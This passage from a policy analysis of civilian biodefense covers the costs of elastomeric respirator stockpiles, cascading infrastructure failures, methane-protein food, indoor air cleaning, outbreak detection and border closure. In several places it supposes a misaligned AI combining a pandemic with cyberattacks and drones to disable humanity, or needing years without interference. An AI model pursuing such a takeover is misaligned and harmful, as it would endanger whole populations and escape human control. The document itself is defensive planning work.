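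These plans cost little in advance, which makes them attractive to a government that won't pay for a stockpile, but they are a poor replacement for one. Rearranging shifts and cleaning the air reduce exposure, though few workplaces could reduce it anywhere near 10,000-fold that way.

### What the masks cost

Snyder-Beattie's team has compared several kinds of mask, spreading the cost over six months of daily use.

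| Type | Cost per person per day | Price of one | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 25–50 cents | 50 cents to $1 | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 10–50 cents | $20–$80 | 100–1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $5–$15 | $600–$2,500 | about 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | $50–$100 | $2,000–$10,000 | about 1 million |

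Elastomeric respirators cost about as much per day as N95s and protect people much better. They also take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Powered respirators protect people even better, but equipping 30 million people with even the cheapest ones would cost $18 billion.

Snyder-Beattie's plan would stockpile 30 million elastomeric respirators for less than $500 million, or at most about $17 each, which is below current prices. The Federation gives a typical price of $20–$40, so the stockpile would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. Wiblin remembered paying $50 for each of his own, and at that price it would cost $1.5 billion. None of these figures includes storage or delivery.

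The price could well fall. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident of reaching $10 by using food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade, fitting one filter instead of two and manufacturing on a much larger scale. But nobody has yet sold tens of millions of these masks at $10, and a government that waited for that price would have no protection in the meantime. Even $1.5 billion is only about 15% of the roughly $10 billion that Snyder-Beattie says the United States spends on missile defense each year.

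Shelf life matters almost as much as price. Snyder-Beattie says the masks last 20 years, so a $10 mask would cost 50 cents a year. The Federation says the rubber or silicone part often lasts ten years and the filters about five, and puts the cost to employers at about $3 per worker per year. It estimates that an infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day, so even at $3 a year the masks would pay for themselves if they prevented one day of infection a year for every 113 workers. They could do that only if people wore them during ordinary flu seasons, which seems unlikely in most offices but possible in hospitals.

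Other countries are probably worse off. China and the United States make most of the world's respirators, and countries without factories could face long delays in a crisis. Wiblin guessed there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. Equipping all of them would cost $10 billion at Snyder-Beattie's target price, or $20 billion to $40 billion at the prices the Federation gives.

### Stockpiles in 2026

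There seems to be no public count of respirators in American stockpiles in 2026, but the national stockpile had about 540 million N95s in 2022. If each worker used one a day, these would last 50 million essential workers about 11 days, or 27 million vital workers 20 days. The stockpile's managers also bought 375,000 elastomeric respirators in 2021 and gave out 96,000 of them while exploring how to use them more widely.

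Federal policy has since put more emphasis on other supplies. According to ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), the national stockpile prioritizes specialized medical products, many of which are hard to buy commercially, while a new program helps state and local governments build their own stocks. Anyone can buy a respirator, so this approach will likely leave much of the responsibility for stocking them to states and employers. That could put masks closer to the people who need them, but it could also leave large gaps, because many states had started getting rid of the protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired.

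Some of that old stock may still work. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes new advice from the federal workplace-safety institute, which recommends that owners take 40 respirators at random from each production lot and put them through three laboratory tests. A sample of 40 would have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty mask if 5% of the lot were faulty, but only a 55% chance if 2% were. The method is therefore good at catching badly deteriorated lots and less good at catching those with a few failures.

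### Reaching workers within a day

Snyder-Beattie wants most vital workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. He described power plant and water workers waking up to find one on their doorstep, and said this would take planning but wasn't a hard technical problem. Wiblin thought delivery to almost every home would take a few days.

A few days seems more realistic for masks in central warehouses. The US Postal Service delivers about 24 million packages a day, so 30 million respirators would take more than a day even if it delivered nothing else. Postal workers would need masks first. Someone would also need a list of the vital workers and their addresses, and a way to prevent theft in transit. During Covid-19, a federal program sped up the delivery of 1.2 billion items of protective equipment, according to CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective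 equipment items*. But speeding up shipments over the course of a pandemic is much easier than equipping a workforce overnight.

A better solution is to keep the masks where people work, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. It recommends that any organization receiving federal emergency-preparedness money should have access to at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee. A workplace with fewer than 50 people could fit its supply in a cardboard box. The Federation would also let employers hold an option to buy masks from a manufacturer instead, but this would bring back the delivery problem.

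Safety rules could still cause delays, because employers who hand out elastomeric respirators normally have to run a full protection program, including medical checks. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) reports that the federal safety regulator has proposed dropping the checks for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators. The proposal doesn't cover elastomeric respirators, which most essential workers would need. The regulator relaxed its rules in earlier pandemics and would probably do so again, but employers could prepare better if it announced in advance when it would.

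### How much this helps against each goal

Masks for vital workers are most useful against an attacker who wants to disable humanity, because they protect the people whose loss would contribute most to that goal. The United States has 27 million such workers, or 8% of its population, which is few enough to equip in advance.

Most of a mass killer's victims would come from the other 92%. Protecting vital workers would still save many of these people if the disease was bad enough to threaten the water and food supply, because people can stay at home only while those services last. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertilizer would alone cause 3 billion people to starve. In a less severe attack, the services would probably keep going even if the workers had no masks. The masks would then save some workers and the people they might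 have infected, but money spent on the wider population might save more lives.

Against a coercer, the benefit of protecting essential workers depends on how much of the threatened harm would come from the breakdown of services. In the earlier example, an attack would cause 100 units of harm, and the government gave in if it expected more than 50. If 70 of the 100 units came from the breakdown and 30 from the disease itself, masks that prevented 80% of the harm from the breakdown would reduce the total to 44, and the government could refuse. If only 40 units came from the breakdown, the same masks would leave 68, and the government would still concede. In both cases, families at home would know that they had no masks and might press the government to make a deal.

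Respirators would help much less against a single release of an agent like anthrax, whatever the attacker's goal, because people would have to be wearing them before anyone knew about the release.

Mulhall and colleagues' definition of vital workers leaves out people who can probably work from home. That makes sense in an ordinary pandemic, but if a misaligned AI combined a pandemic with the cyberattacks and drones that worry Snyder-Beattie, a government might need many more people at work, including cyber defenders, soldiers and technicians who could shut down a data center by hand. Some cyber defenders could normally work from home, but not if the attack cut off their connections or made them unsafe to use.

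Nobody seems to have counted these extra workers. If there were 5 million of them, equipping them at $30 each would cost $150 million, a modest addition to the stockpile. Deciding in advance who they are and putting masks in their workplaces would be harder, since few of them work for a water or power company that already has an emergency plan.

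## Keeping power, food and factories running

Even if its workers stay healthy, a utility still needs supplies. In August 2021 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, asked residents to stop watering their lawns and washing their cars, as Schneider (2021) reported in *Florida mayor urges water limits because of COVID-19 surge*. The city treats its water with liquid oxygen, which hospitals urgently needed for Covid-19 patients. According to *With virus cases down, Tampa and Orlando resume usual water use*, the utility expected only half its usual oxygen delivery. Tampa's water department switched to chlorine at about the same time. Both cities got through the shortage, Tampa by using a substitute and Orlando by cutting nonessential water use.

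### How one failure causes another

Mulhall and colleagues describe how a more severe pandemic could set off a chain of failures. If the power grid fails, water pumps stop once their backup fuel runs out. Families without water can't wash their hands or stay at home for long. More people catch the disease, including some who run the grid and the water system, and their absence leads to more failures.

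Suppose the disease at first keeps 10% of vital workers at home, and every ten absences cause breakdowns that keep another five people away. Those five keep away two or three more, and so on, until 20% are absent. If each absence causes k further absences, an initial share A grows to

A ÷ (1 − k)

This is the same formula as for an outbreak that dies out. If k is 0.8, the same 10% becomes 50%, and if k is 1 or more, absences keep growing until services stop. Nobody has measured k, but it probably rises as spare staff and supplies run out, so a system that copes with a small shock could fail suddenly in a larger one.

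Covid-19 showed little sign of a runaway process. American farms lacked about 1.9% of their labor, and production fell by 2.6% in 2020. There is some evidence, though, that utility cutoffs spread infection. In *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Jowers, Timmins and colleagues (2021) studied American counties that stopped utilities from cutting off customers. They estimated that a national ban from March to November 2020 would have reduced infections by 8.7% and deaths by 14.8%.

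The researchers accounted for differences such as income, mask rules and stay-at-home orders, but acknowledged that they could not prove cause and effect (Medical Xpress, 2021). The estimates look too large. The same analysis suggests that limits on evictions would have prevented another 40.7% of deaths, so the two policies together would have prevented more than half if their effects added up. Counties that protect poor households probably differ in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Still, losing water or power probably makes people more likely to fall ill, and a whole city losing them would be much worse than a few households losing them.

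Failures can also spread through communications. People can work from home only while they have electricity and an internet connection, and Mulhall and colleagues cite a 69% rise in outages caused by lack of power between the second quarters of 2019 and 2020. Backup generators help until their fuel runs out, but operators without priority contracts may be unable to buy more. Staff shortages make outages more likely, because tired people make more mistakes and over 70% of data-center outages in one survey involved human error.

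Some problems appear only in a long emergency. Nuclear plants need refueling every 18 to 24 months, and each refueling brings hundreds of specialists into close contact. A country like France, which gets 65% of its electricity from nuclear power, could postpone some of this work for a few months but not indefinitely.

Most ways of weakening these links are cheap. Utilities can agree to lend each other staff and equipment, train workers to cover each other's jobs, and arrange priority fuel deliveries. Governments can ban utilities from disconnecting customers. Mulhall and colleagues also cite research suggesting that sharing tasks among existing staff, instead of hiring replacements, could double the labor available at an epidemic's peak, because new employees bring in infections.

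Mulhall's employer, the nonprofit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), says that such plans may be at least as cost-effective as stockpiling, based on its first simple models. ALLFED hopes to raise money to write the plans, so someone else should check that comparison. A European Union law already requires member states to assess risks to critical services every four years, but ALLFED isn't sure whether these assessments can cover extreme pandemics.

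### Making medicines and masks during the crisis

Respirators and stockpiles mostly give people more time. Ending the emergency would probably require a vaccine or drug that didn't exist when it began, and factories would have to make it during the crisis.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that some Covid-19 vaccines had supply chains with over 200 components from many countries. If each of 200 components had a 99% chance of arriving on time, and the manufacturer had no substitutes, the chance that they all arrived would be

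0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 82%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real manufacturers can often find another supplier and one problem may delay many components at once. But they show why a country can't secure its vaccine supply by protecting only its own vaccine factories. Snyder-Beattie considers the United States unusually self-sufficient in food and energy, but he accepts that vaccine production might require protecting a very large number of people elsewhere.

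Masks are simpler to make, but before Covid-19, American factories produced only about 1.3 million N95s a day. If 27 million vital workers each used one a day, they would need about 20 times that many. Reusable respirators avoid much of this problem, and mask factories can protect their workers with their own products.

Mirror bacteria would make people dependent on industry for much longer. Snyder-Beattie thinks everyone might have to take antibiotics every day for the rest of their lives, because treating an infection after it started might not work. Even if the United States used all its antibiotic production for this, including what it now gives to farm animals, it could cover only about 10% of its population. A long power cut at the antibiotic factories could kill the people these drugs had been protecting.

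A working industrial economy can change what it makes quickly when a government is desperate. By Snyder-Beattie's figures, the United States was spending about 41% of its GDP on the Second World War by the end of it, and Japan 76%. The same share of American GDP today would be about $12 trillion a year. But that money would be of little use if the factories had no power or parts.

### Feeding people without crops

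A few years ago, Snyder-Beattie's team asked a researcher to imagine that every crop died at the worst point in the harvest cycle and that nobody could ever grow crops again. The team expected that nobody could survive this, and planned to make the scenario milder until people could. But the researcher found that the United States could feed its whole population for 500 years by growing bacteria that eat natural gas.

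Operators would bubble natural gas and oxygen through tanks of water containing the bacteria, then remove the water and dry the bacteria into a powder. Snyder-Beattie said this would take about 15% of American natural gas production and 6% of American electricity. He first estimated that the new plants would cost about $200 billion, but later corrected this to about $500 billion.

García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Methane Single Cell Protein* what it would take to meet all the world's calorie needs this way. Their figures allow a rough check, because the United States has about 4.3% of the world's people, produces a quarter of its gas and uses 18% of its electricity.

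| | Snyder-Beattie, for the US | García Martínez and colleagues, for the world | The world figure scaled to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 15% of US output | up to 97% of world output | up to 17% of US output |
| Electricity | 6% of US supply | up to 25% of world supply | up to 6% of US supply |
| Cost of plant | about $500 billion | $4.1–6.1 trillion | $175–260 billion |

The gas and electricity figures agree well. The published costs are closer to Snyder-Beattie's original figure than to his correction. But they come from a company's projections, since nobody had built a full-scale plant when the study appeared, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

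Snyder-Beattie described the powder as a complete diet apart from some vitamins and minerals, but García Martínez and colleagues think people would be unlikely to survive on it alone. Unprocessed, it contains a lot of nucleic acid (DNA and RNA), which can cause gout and kidney stones if people eat too much. An adult could therefore safely eat only about 234 calories of the powder a day, around a ninth of what they need. Heat treatment can remove most of the nucleic acid, but nobody has published a study of how well humans digest these bacteria.

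García Martínez and colleagues suggest using the bacteria only for protein, which would supply 19–31% of people's calories. Other foods would have to provide the rest, and if crops could never grow again, these could include sugar made from wood and fat made from petroleum. The estimate that America could feed itself therefore seems right about calories, but the country would need several new food industries.

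Construction time may be a bigger obstacle than gas supply. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that a plant would normally take 87 weeks to build, or 27 weeks if crews worked around the clock. With unlimited money and workers, enough plants to feed everyone could be running at full capacity in about 13 months. If the world spent only what it currently invests each year in chemicals, power, paper and similar industries, about $489 billion, it would meet only 2% of its calorie needs by the end of the first year. Meeting all of them would take about ten years.

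People would have to live on stored food in the meantime. Snyder-Beattie estimated that the United States has about 18 months' worth just before a harvest, mostly because people could eat the corn, soy and wheat intended for animals. Just after a harvest, he put it at perhaps six years' worth, correcting his initial figure of two. The higher figure is plausible because American farmers grow several times as many calories as Americans eat. China also has large stocks, but many European countries have only about six months' worth, and García Martínez and colleagues cite three to six months for the world.

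The United States could probably build the plants before its food ran out, but they would cost $500 billion, more than the whole world invests in those industries in a year. Europe would run out before it could build its plants, unless it could import food or find quicker substitutes. García Martínez and colleagues mention seaweed farms and simple greenhouses, which are faster to build but produce less protein. Greenhouses wouldn't help if a disease killed crops inside them too.

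Companies could build some of the plants now. According to the review *Biological conversion of methane to organic molecules*, Calysta and Unibio already use the bacteria in animal feed. A full-scale plant costing about $330 million could provide the minimum protein for up to 2.6 million people, so about 130 plants, costing roughly $43 billion, could cover the United States. Companies could sell fish food from the plants in normal times and install equipment in advance to remove nucleic acid. Preparing standard designs and choosing sites would be a cheaper first step. Open Philanthropy has recommended a $30,000 contract for a public study of the costs.

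Farmers can also switch crops, and breeders can develop resistant ones, which is partly why Snyder-Beattie worries less about attacks on crops. That seems reasonable if industry keeps working. García Martínez and colleagues assume it would, and say a catastrophe that destroyed industry would require different solutions.

### Disease combined with damage to infrastructure

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023) what would happen to farming if the world lost its electricity and most of its industry. They name four possible causes: high-altitude nuclear explosions, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so frightening that people stopped maintaining the grid.

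Researchers compared yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world with how much fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery farmers used, then estimated yields without these inputs. In the first year, while farmers could still ration existing stocks, yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would fall by 35–48%. They could fall by up to 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, but would fall much less in most African countries.

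The true losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out the loss of improved crop varieties. It also leaves out what happens after harvest. Farmers might still grow enough to feed many people, especially if people ate the grain that now goes to animals, but workers would have to process the food and carry it to cities without much fuel. A pandemic would make both jobs harder. Mulhall and colleagues cite research suggesting that losing industry for a year could cause famine even in the United States.

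The kind of damage determines how long people would be without power. Operators can sometimes restore a grid within hours or days of a cyberattack that leaves the equipment intact. If an attack destroys large transformers, manufacturers may need 12 to 24 months to make replacements, because they build many of them to order. Far fewer stockpiles of food or fuel would last that long. During a pandemic, the transformer factories would also be short of staff.

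Snyder-Beattie admits that his plan isn't robust to nuclear strikes, but respirators would still help against fallout by keeping radioactive dust out of people's lungs. They can't block radiation from dust on the ground.

Much of the rest of biodefense depends on electricity. Without it, fans can't push clean air into houses and laboratories can't test sewage for new pathogens. Developing a vaccine would be even harder, because it requires laboratories, factories and transport to work at the same time. Disinfectant and stored food would remain useful until they ran out. Mirror bacteria might destroy crops while infecting people, which could cause a similar double crisis without a second attack, though the grid would start out intact.

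Mulhall and colleagues list some fallbacks. People could convert engines to run on gas from heated wood, as many did during the Second World War, or use animals to pull plows and water carts. Shortwave radio could replace some of the telephone network. But there is little guidance on how a large city could treat water from rivers and wells, or on whether food deliveries, water trucks or mask factories should get the remaining fuel. Governments could settle those questions now at almost no cost. They could also store spare transformers, but these would cost much more and help only if they fit the equipment they replaced.

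### What each attacker gains from disruption

A coercer may need only a brief disruption. In the earlier example, the government conceded if it expected an attack to do more than 50 units of harm. Suppose an attack would stop food and water deliveries for nine days, and each day without supplies would do 10 units of harm. The government would expect 90 units and concede. If households and local stores held enough for five days, the expected harm would fall to 40 units and the government could refuse. A few days of water, food and backup fuel could therefore defeat a threat that a much more ambitious plan for rebuilding industry would not address. Telling people in advance where the reserves are and how long they will last would also make panic less likely.

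Disruption helps an attacker who wants mass casualties because it can cause deaths from hunger, cold, dirty water and lack of medical care. It can also delay medicines. If an epidemic were killing 10,000 people a day and a missing component delayed an effective vaccine by 90 days, up to 900,000 more people could die. But if a disease didn't threaten basic services, money for masks and clean air would save more people than money for the grid.

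Whether a disabling attack succeeds depends largely on whether industry survives. Even after terrible losses, people with electricity, food and working factories could make medicines, replace equipment and organize against the attacker. If power, food supplies and factories all failed, the survivors might be too busy finding food and water to do anything else. A misaligned AI that depended on the same power plants and chip factories would face difficulties too, but people couldn't count on it failing first.

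Destroying industry still might not disable everyone. If Moersdorf and colleagues are right, many African farmers would keep most of their harvests, and their societies could eventually help rebuild others. This would probably defeat an attacker who needed humanity never to recover. It would help less against an AI that needed only a few years without interference, because communities cut off from fuel and communications could do little about a data center on another continent.

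Against this goal, a government has to protect both the services people use every day and the factories needed to repair them. Nobody has a complete list of those factories. Mulhall and colleagues studied food, water, energy, telecommunications and mask production, but say transport, healthcare and fuel refining need more work. Equipment that takes years to replace needs particular attention, because a country can't make up for a missing transformer by hiring more people or working longer shifts.

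## Protecting the whole population

People with power, water and food can stay at home for a while, but most eventually have to see a doctor, help a relative or go back to work. Protecting them takes masks for everyone, cleaner air in shared buildings, and enough warning to start using both. A government can also try to keep the disease out of the country.

### A mask for every person

The cost depends mostly on how many people get a mask and which kind they get.

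| Who gets one | People | At $10 each | At $25 each | At $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital workers in the US | 27 million | $270 million | $675 million | $5.4 billion |
| Everyone in the US | 340 million | $3.4 billion | $8.5 billion | $68 billion |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The lowest price is Andrew Snyder-Beattie's target for elastomeric respirators. In the RAND review *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) assume a price of $25 for a version that also filters exhaled breath. They expect the government would pay about $50 if it wanted them all within a year, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. The highest price is what Gopal and colleagues would accept for a comfortable powered mask that needs no fitting. The totals exclude storage and delivery.

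Supplying masks to the whole world for $50 billion to $100 billion would require a price of about $6 to $12 per person. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists could cover a small country, saying "$50 million and no more pandemics in Norway". That amount is about right for Norway's 5.6 million people, but it wouldn't guarantee an end to pandemics there, because masks work only while people wear them.

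Experts disagree about how well the cheaper masks would protect the public. Gopal and colleagues think that without fit testing, most people would get less than tenfold protection from an elastomeric respirator. Patel and colleagues cite a federal study in which such masks averaged about 200-fold protection during simulated work, and note that some models fit most people on the first try. Both could be partly right, because the average can be high even if a minority of people have bad leaks. An employer can find those people and give them a different mask, but nobody can fit-test 340 million people in a week. Children would also need smaller sizes. Patel and colleagues recommend giving masks to randomly chosen workers without training them, then measuring how well the masks protect them, which would resolve much of the disagreement for adults.

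Gopal and colleagues would give masks to vital workers first and have everyone else stay at home until factories had made enough for them too. Once the whole population was protected, a country could eradicate the disease within its borders. To equip the other 313 million Americans in six months, factories would have to make about 1.7 million reusable masks a day, slightly more than the number of disposable N95s they made daily before Covid-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warns that increasing production of even single-use masks can take months. A government that doesn't build the larger stockpile is relying on people being able to stay at home until factories make enough masks.

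### Smallpox vaccine and the attacker's cost advantage

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker might need only $100,000 to $1 million to obtain the virus, which would mean that the defender spent 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. He couldn't think of another area of national security with such a lopsided ratio. The ratio probably overstates the attacker's advantage, since Aum Shinrikyo spent millions without producing a working biological weapon. But even if the attacker's costs were ten times higher, the defender would still have spent 100 to 1,000 times as much.

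The smallpox vaccine cost a little over $3 a dose, about a third of the price of a $10 mask, but it protects people only against smallpox and its close relatives. If vaccines against other agents cost the same, a government could protect everyone against three agents for the price of one mask per person, and an attacker could choose a fourth. The real cost would be higher, because somebody has to develop each vaccine first.

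Masks for all Americans would cost thousands of times more than a $1 million attack, but the government wouldn't have to buy new ones for the next airborne agent.

Snyder-Beattie illustrates the defender's advantage with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender could both release anything they liked into a box with one person inside, the attacker would probably win. Now suppose ten people are in ten connected boxes, and the attacker can infect only the first. The defender may lose that person but can save the others by building walls between the boxes. Real people are spread out in a similar way, and a pathogen cannot get through a good wall or filter.

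American spending doesn't yet reflect this. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticizes rules that require some of the government's countermeasure money to go primarily to pharmaceuticals.

### Cleaning indoor air

Engineers measure clean air in equivalent air changes per hour. One air change removes or kills about 63% of airborne pathogens in an hour, two about 86% and three about 95%. Fresh air, filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapor all count toward the total, so a building can combine them.

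Patel and colleagues worked out how much clean air people would need alongside masks in a near-worst case. They assumed that an infected person breathes out 10,000 infectious doses an hour, and considered a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours in rooms with one infected person per 100 cubic meters. To keep the worker's average intake below one dose,

wearer's protection factor × infected person's protection factor × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

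If both people wear masks with a protection factor of 200, the combined protection factor is 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour are enough. Without masks, the room would need 100,000 air changes an hour, which is impossible.

A member of the public who visits the same room for one hour needs a thousandth as much protection, which 100 air changes an hour would provide without masks. Even then, the visitor would inhale one dose on average and have about a 63% chance of inhaling at least one. Clean air alone would therefore be a poor defense against a disease this contagious. It could do much more against an ordinary respiratory virus, because cutting transmission by half or two-thirds may be enough to make an outbreak shrink.

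Patel and colleagues calculate that 10 million portable filters, costing $500 million to $1 billion, could supply 2.5 air changes an hour to all vital workplaces. They base this on a homemade box-fan filter that delivered about 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour in one study. The same device could serve a home of 160 square meters. Supplying one to each of about 130 million American households would cost $6.5 billion to $13 billion, more than the $10 masks. For a disease that spreads only between people, filters would do more good in clinics, shops and schools than in homes where nobody is ill.

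**Ultraviolet light.** In the 1940s, some schools installed ultraviolet lamps high on the walls, away from people's eyes and skin. According to Gopal and colleagues, the lamps helped suppress tuberculosis and possibly chickenpox, but did much less where children also rode in buses without them. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength and is absorbed by the outer layers of the skin and eye, so it can probably shine directly on people. At levels already allowed in North American workplaces, it can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute, which is equivalent to about 138 air changes an hour, compared with 20 in an aircraft cabin. Gopal and colleagues wanted more research on the safety of higher levels, and trials of how much the lights reduce transmission in places where people meet. Few buildings have far-ultraviolet lights, so they would be little use in an emergency tomorrow.

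Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol vapors damage and dry out airborne pathogens. Theaters use propylene glycol in fog machines, and gas companies use triethylene glycol to process natural gas. Snyder-Beattie says that studies in military barracks in the 1940s found up to a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens. He expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a normal building, because moving air carries the vapor away. The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and some of its homes, and people could spread it with humidifiers or damp towels. Triethylene glycol seems very safe, although Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of long-term exposure. Nobody has worked out how to distribute it in a crisis.

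Households could improvise some protection by cleaning surfaces with bleach, ethanol or hypochlorous acid, a disinfectant that people can make from salt water and electricity. Snyder-Beattie's team has also suggested making filters from home insulation and using furnace fans to push air through them. Someone needs to test whether ordinary families could build these filters properly within a week or two.

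The evidence for these measures is uneven, and much of the best of it is about 80 years old.

| Measure | What people have measured | What they have only calculated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| High-mounted ultraviolet lamps | Less tuberculosis in 1940s schools | The effect on a faster-spreading disease |
| Far-ultraviolet light | How quickly it inactivates airborne viruses | How far it could reduce transmission if installed in most public spaces |
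| Glycol vapor | Fewer airborne pathogens in 1940s barracks | A 30-fold reduction in ordinary buildings, and national coverage |
| Box-fan filters | The clean-air output of one homemade design | Protection of all vital workplaces |
| Sealed homes with filtered tents | The airtightness of some energy-efficient houses | Whether the complete system would keep people alive |

Patel and colleagues propose a test on military bases that have little contact with the outside world. Some bases would use masks, clean air and distancing while others carried on as usual, and researchers would compare how often colds and flu spread. Failure would show that the defenses needed work, but success would be less conclusive because colds and flu are much less contagious than the disease in the calculations.

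### Sealed homes against mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could enter houses with the outdoor air. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest sealing houses, pumping in filtered air so that any leaks flow outward, and putting a filtered tent inside for eating and sleeping. They estimate that people would need an average protection factor of about 100 million over the first year.

The outer shell of their design has a calculated protection factor of 200 million, even without masks or tents, but the calculation assumes that no outdoor air leaks in. If outdoor air equal to just 1% of the house's volume leaked in every hour, the same formula would give a factor of only about 200. The design also assumes that two filters in a row multiply each other's protection perfectly, although research at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that the second adds less. Patel and colleagues recommend building and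 testing prototypes before deployment, which seems right.

The requirement may be far too strict. It assumes that one bacterium is enough to infect someone, and that mirror bacteria eventually become as common outdoors as all airborne bacteria are now. Snyder-Beattie expects only traces of them, and thinks a 100-fold mask might be sufficient. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a million, so working out more accurately how mirror bacteria would spread could save more money than improving the tents.

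### How much warning a hidden disease allows

Stored masks are useless if nobody knows there is a reason to wear them. This could happen with the "stealth" disease that Gopal and colleagues describe, which would be like an airborne HIV, spreading with few symptoms and causing severe illness or death years later.

If infections double every three days and scientists detect the disease when it has infected 0.1% of people, ten more doublings, or about 30 days, would infect everyone. The table shows the number of days until half the population has caught it, assuming steady doubling.

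| Share infected at detection | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 days | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 27 days | 14 days |
| 0.01% | 37 days | 20 days |

The faster rate comes from China's Covid-19 outbreak after the country lifted restrictions in December 2022, though changes in reporting may have distorted the figure. Patel and colleagues aim to detect a disease before it infects 1% of people. They estimate that daily genetic testing of nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater could do this for about $260 million a year. Detection at 0.1% would come only five days sooner at the faster rate, or ten at the slower one.

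Real epidemics slow down as they spread, because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. The disease also tends to reach people with many contacts first, then spread more slowly among those with few. In a simple model that includes only the first effect, a disease that starts by doubling every three days takes 39 days to go from 0.1% to 90% of the population, compared with 29 days with steady doubling. Most of the extra time comes after the majority have already caught it. Laboratory testing, official decisions and deliveries would also take up some of the month before anyone put on a mask.

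### Whether people would act on the warning

Heeding a warning about a stealth disease would require people to change their lives when nobody was in the hospital. Gopal and colleagues expect elected politicians to be among the least likely to act, because acting would hurt them politically right away, while the harm from the disease might appear only after they had left office. Many voters would also think the threat was a hoax.

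Covid-19 gives some reason for pessimism. Snyder-Beattie thinks it was deadly enough to do great damage but not deadly enough to make people do whatever it took to stop it. SARS, a related disease that was roughly ten times as deadly, provoked a stronger response, and countries such as South Korea contained it. If people need to see deaths to be persuaded to act, a disease that kills people only years after infecting them would be very hard to fight.

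Gopal and colleagues would recruit respected scientists and doctors in advance and ask them to judge a threat within days. They expect experts to agree quickly if the pathogen's genes show clear signs of deliberate engineering. They also think people would pay attention if the armed forces ordered service members and their families to take precautions. These ideas are sensible, but no country has tested them on a disease without visible victims. Patel and colleagues assume that everyone complies, so their results show what the equipment could do if people behaved almost perfectly.

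Clean air protects even people who don't believe the warning. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.79 others, the estimate for the original Covid-19 virus. If everyone else carried on as before, about 64% of people would have to withdraw completely from contact with others before the outbreak shrank. If filters and lights had already halved transmission, about 28% would have to. A country whose citizens distrust its government may therefore get more from clean air than from masks.

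Even a late warning would help, because scientists would probably have at least a year to develop treatments before the first people became seriously ill. Those treatments could hold off illness, as modern drugs can hold off AIDS indefinitely in people with HIV. Many people might avoid getting tested unless they believed a treatment was possible.

### Closing the border

A country can also try to keep a disease out, or eliminate it after it arrives. During Covid-19, China, New Zealand and Singapore used strict controls on movement. China suppressed widespread transmission for nearly three years, until the more contagious Omicron variant overwhelmed its controls.

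A border closure that lets some infected travelers through delays an outbreak only briefly. If it stops 90% of them, and infections inside the country double every three days, the outbreak reaches any given size about ten days later than it would with an open border. Stopping 99% delays it by about 20 days.

Border controls protect a country much better if it can also end the outbreaks that get through. If distancing, masks and clean air lower the reproduction number to 0.5, each infected traveler leads to only about two cases in total, including the traveler. The country can then keep functioning until a vaccine arrives. Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, so a place that kept the virus out until vaccines arrived avoided most of the danger.

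Border closure works less well against deliberate attacks. An attacker might release a disease inside the country, or in several cities at once, before anyone considered closing a border. A stealth disease would probably have crossed most borders before scientists noticed it. Long closures also interrupt imports of medicines and spare parts, so a country that plans to close its border needs larger reserves of both. Border closure is most useful to a country that learns early of an outbreak elsewhere, has few entry points and can control any cases that still get in.

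### What wide coverage adds against each goal

When an attacker seeks mass casualties, the value of protection grows with each person protected, so the main question is cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance over 20 years of an attack in which masks for the general public would save a million lives. The masks would then save an expected 10,000 lives. Buying them for the 313 million Americans who aren't vital workers would cost $3.1 billion at $10 each, or about $310,000 per expected life saved. At $200 each, they would cost about $6.3 million per expected life saved. The $10 mask looks like very good value if it fits most people, while the case for the $200 mask depends much more on how likely the attack is.

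Clean air also has its clearest advantage over masks against this goal. Filters that run every day protect people before anyone recognizes an attack, and they can reduce indoor exposure to agents that don't spread between people. They also recover some of their cost in normal years by reducing infectious disease, which costs American employers an estimated $300 billion a year in lost productivity.

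Masks for the public can help a government resist coercion even if nobody ever wears them. In the earlier example, masks for vital workers reduced the expected harm only to 68 units, still above the 50 at which the government gave in. If protection for everyone else also halved the 60 units of harm from disease, the total would fall to 38, and the government could refuse.

Families who already had masks at home would have less reason to demand that their government make a deal with the attacker. If the masks were still in a warehouse, people might panic about who would get one first, which would help the attacker. A government could therefore get more political benefit from distributing masks before any threat than from announcing a larger stockpile.

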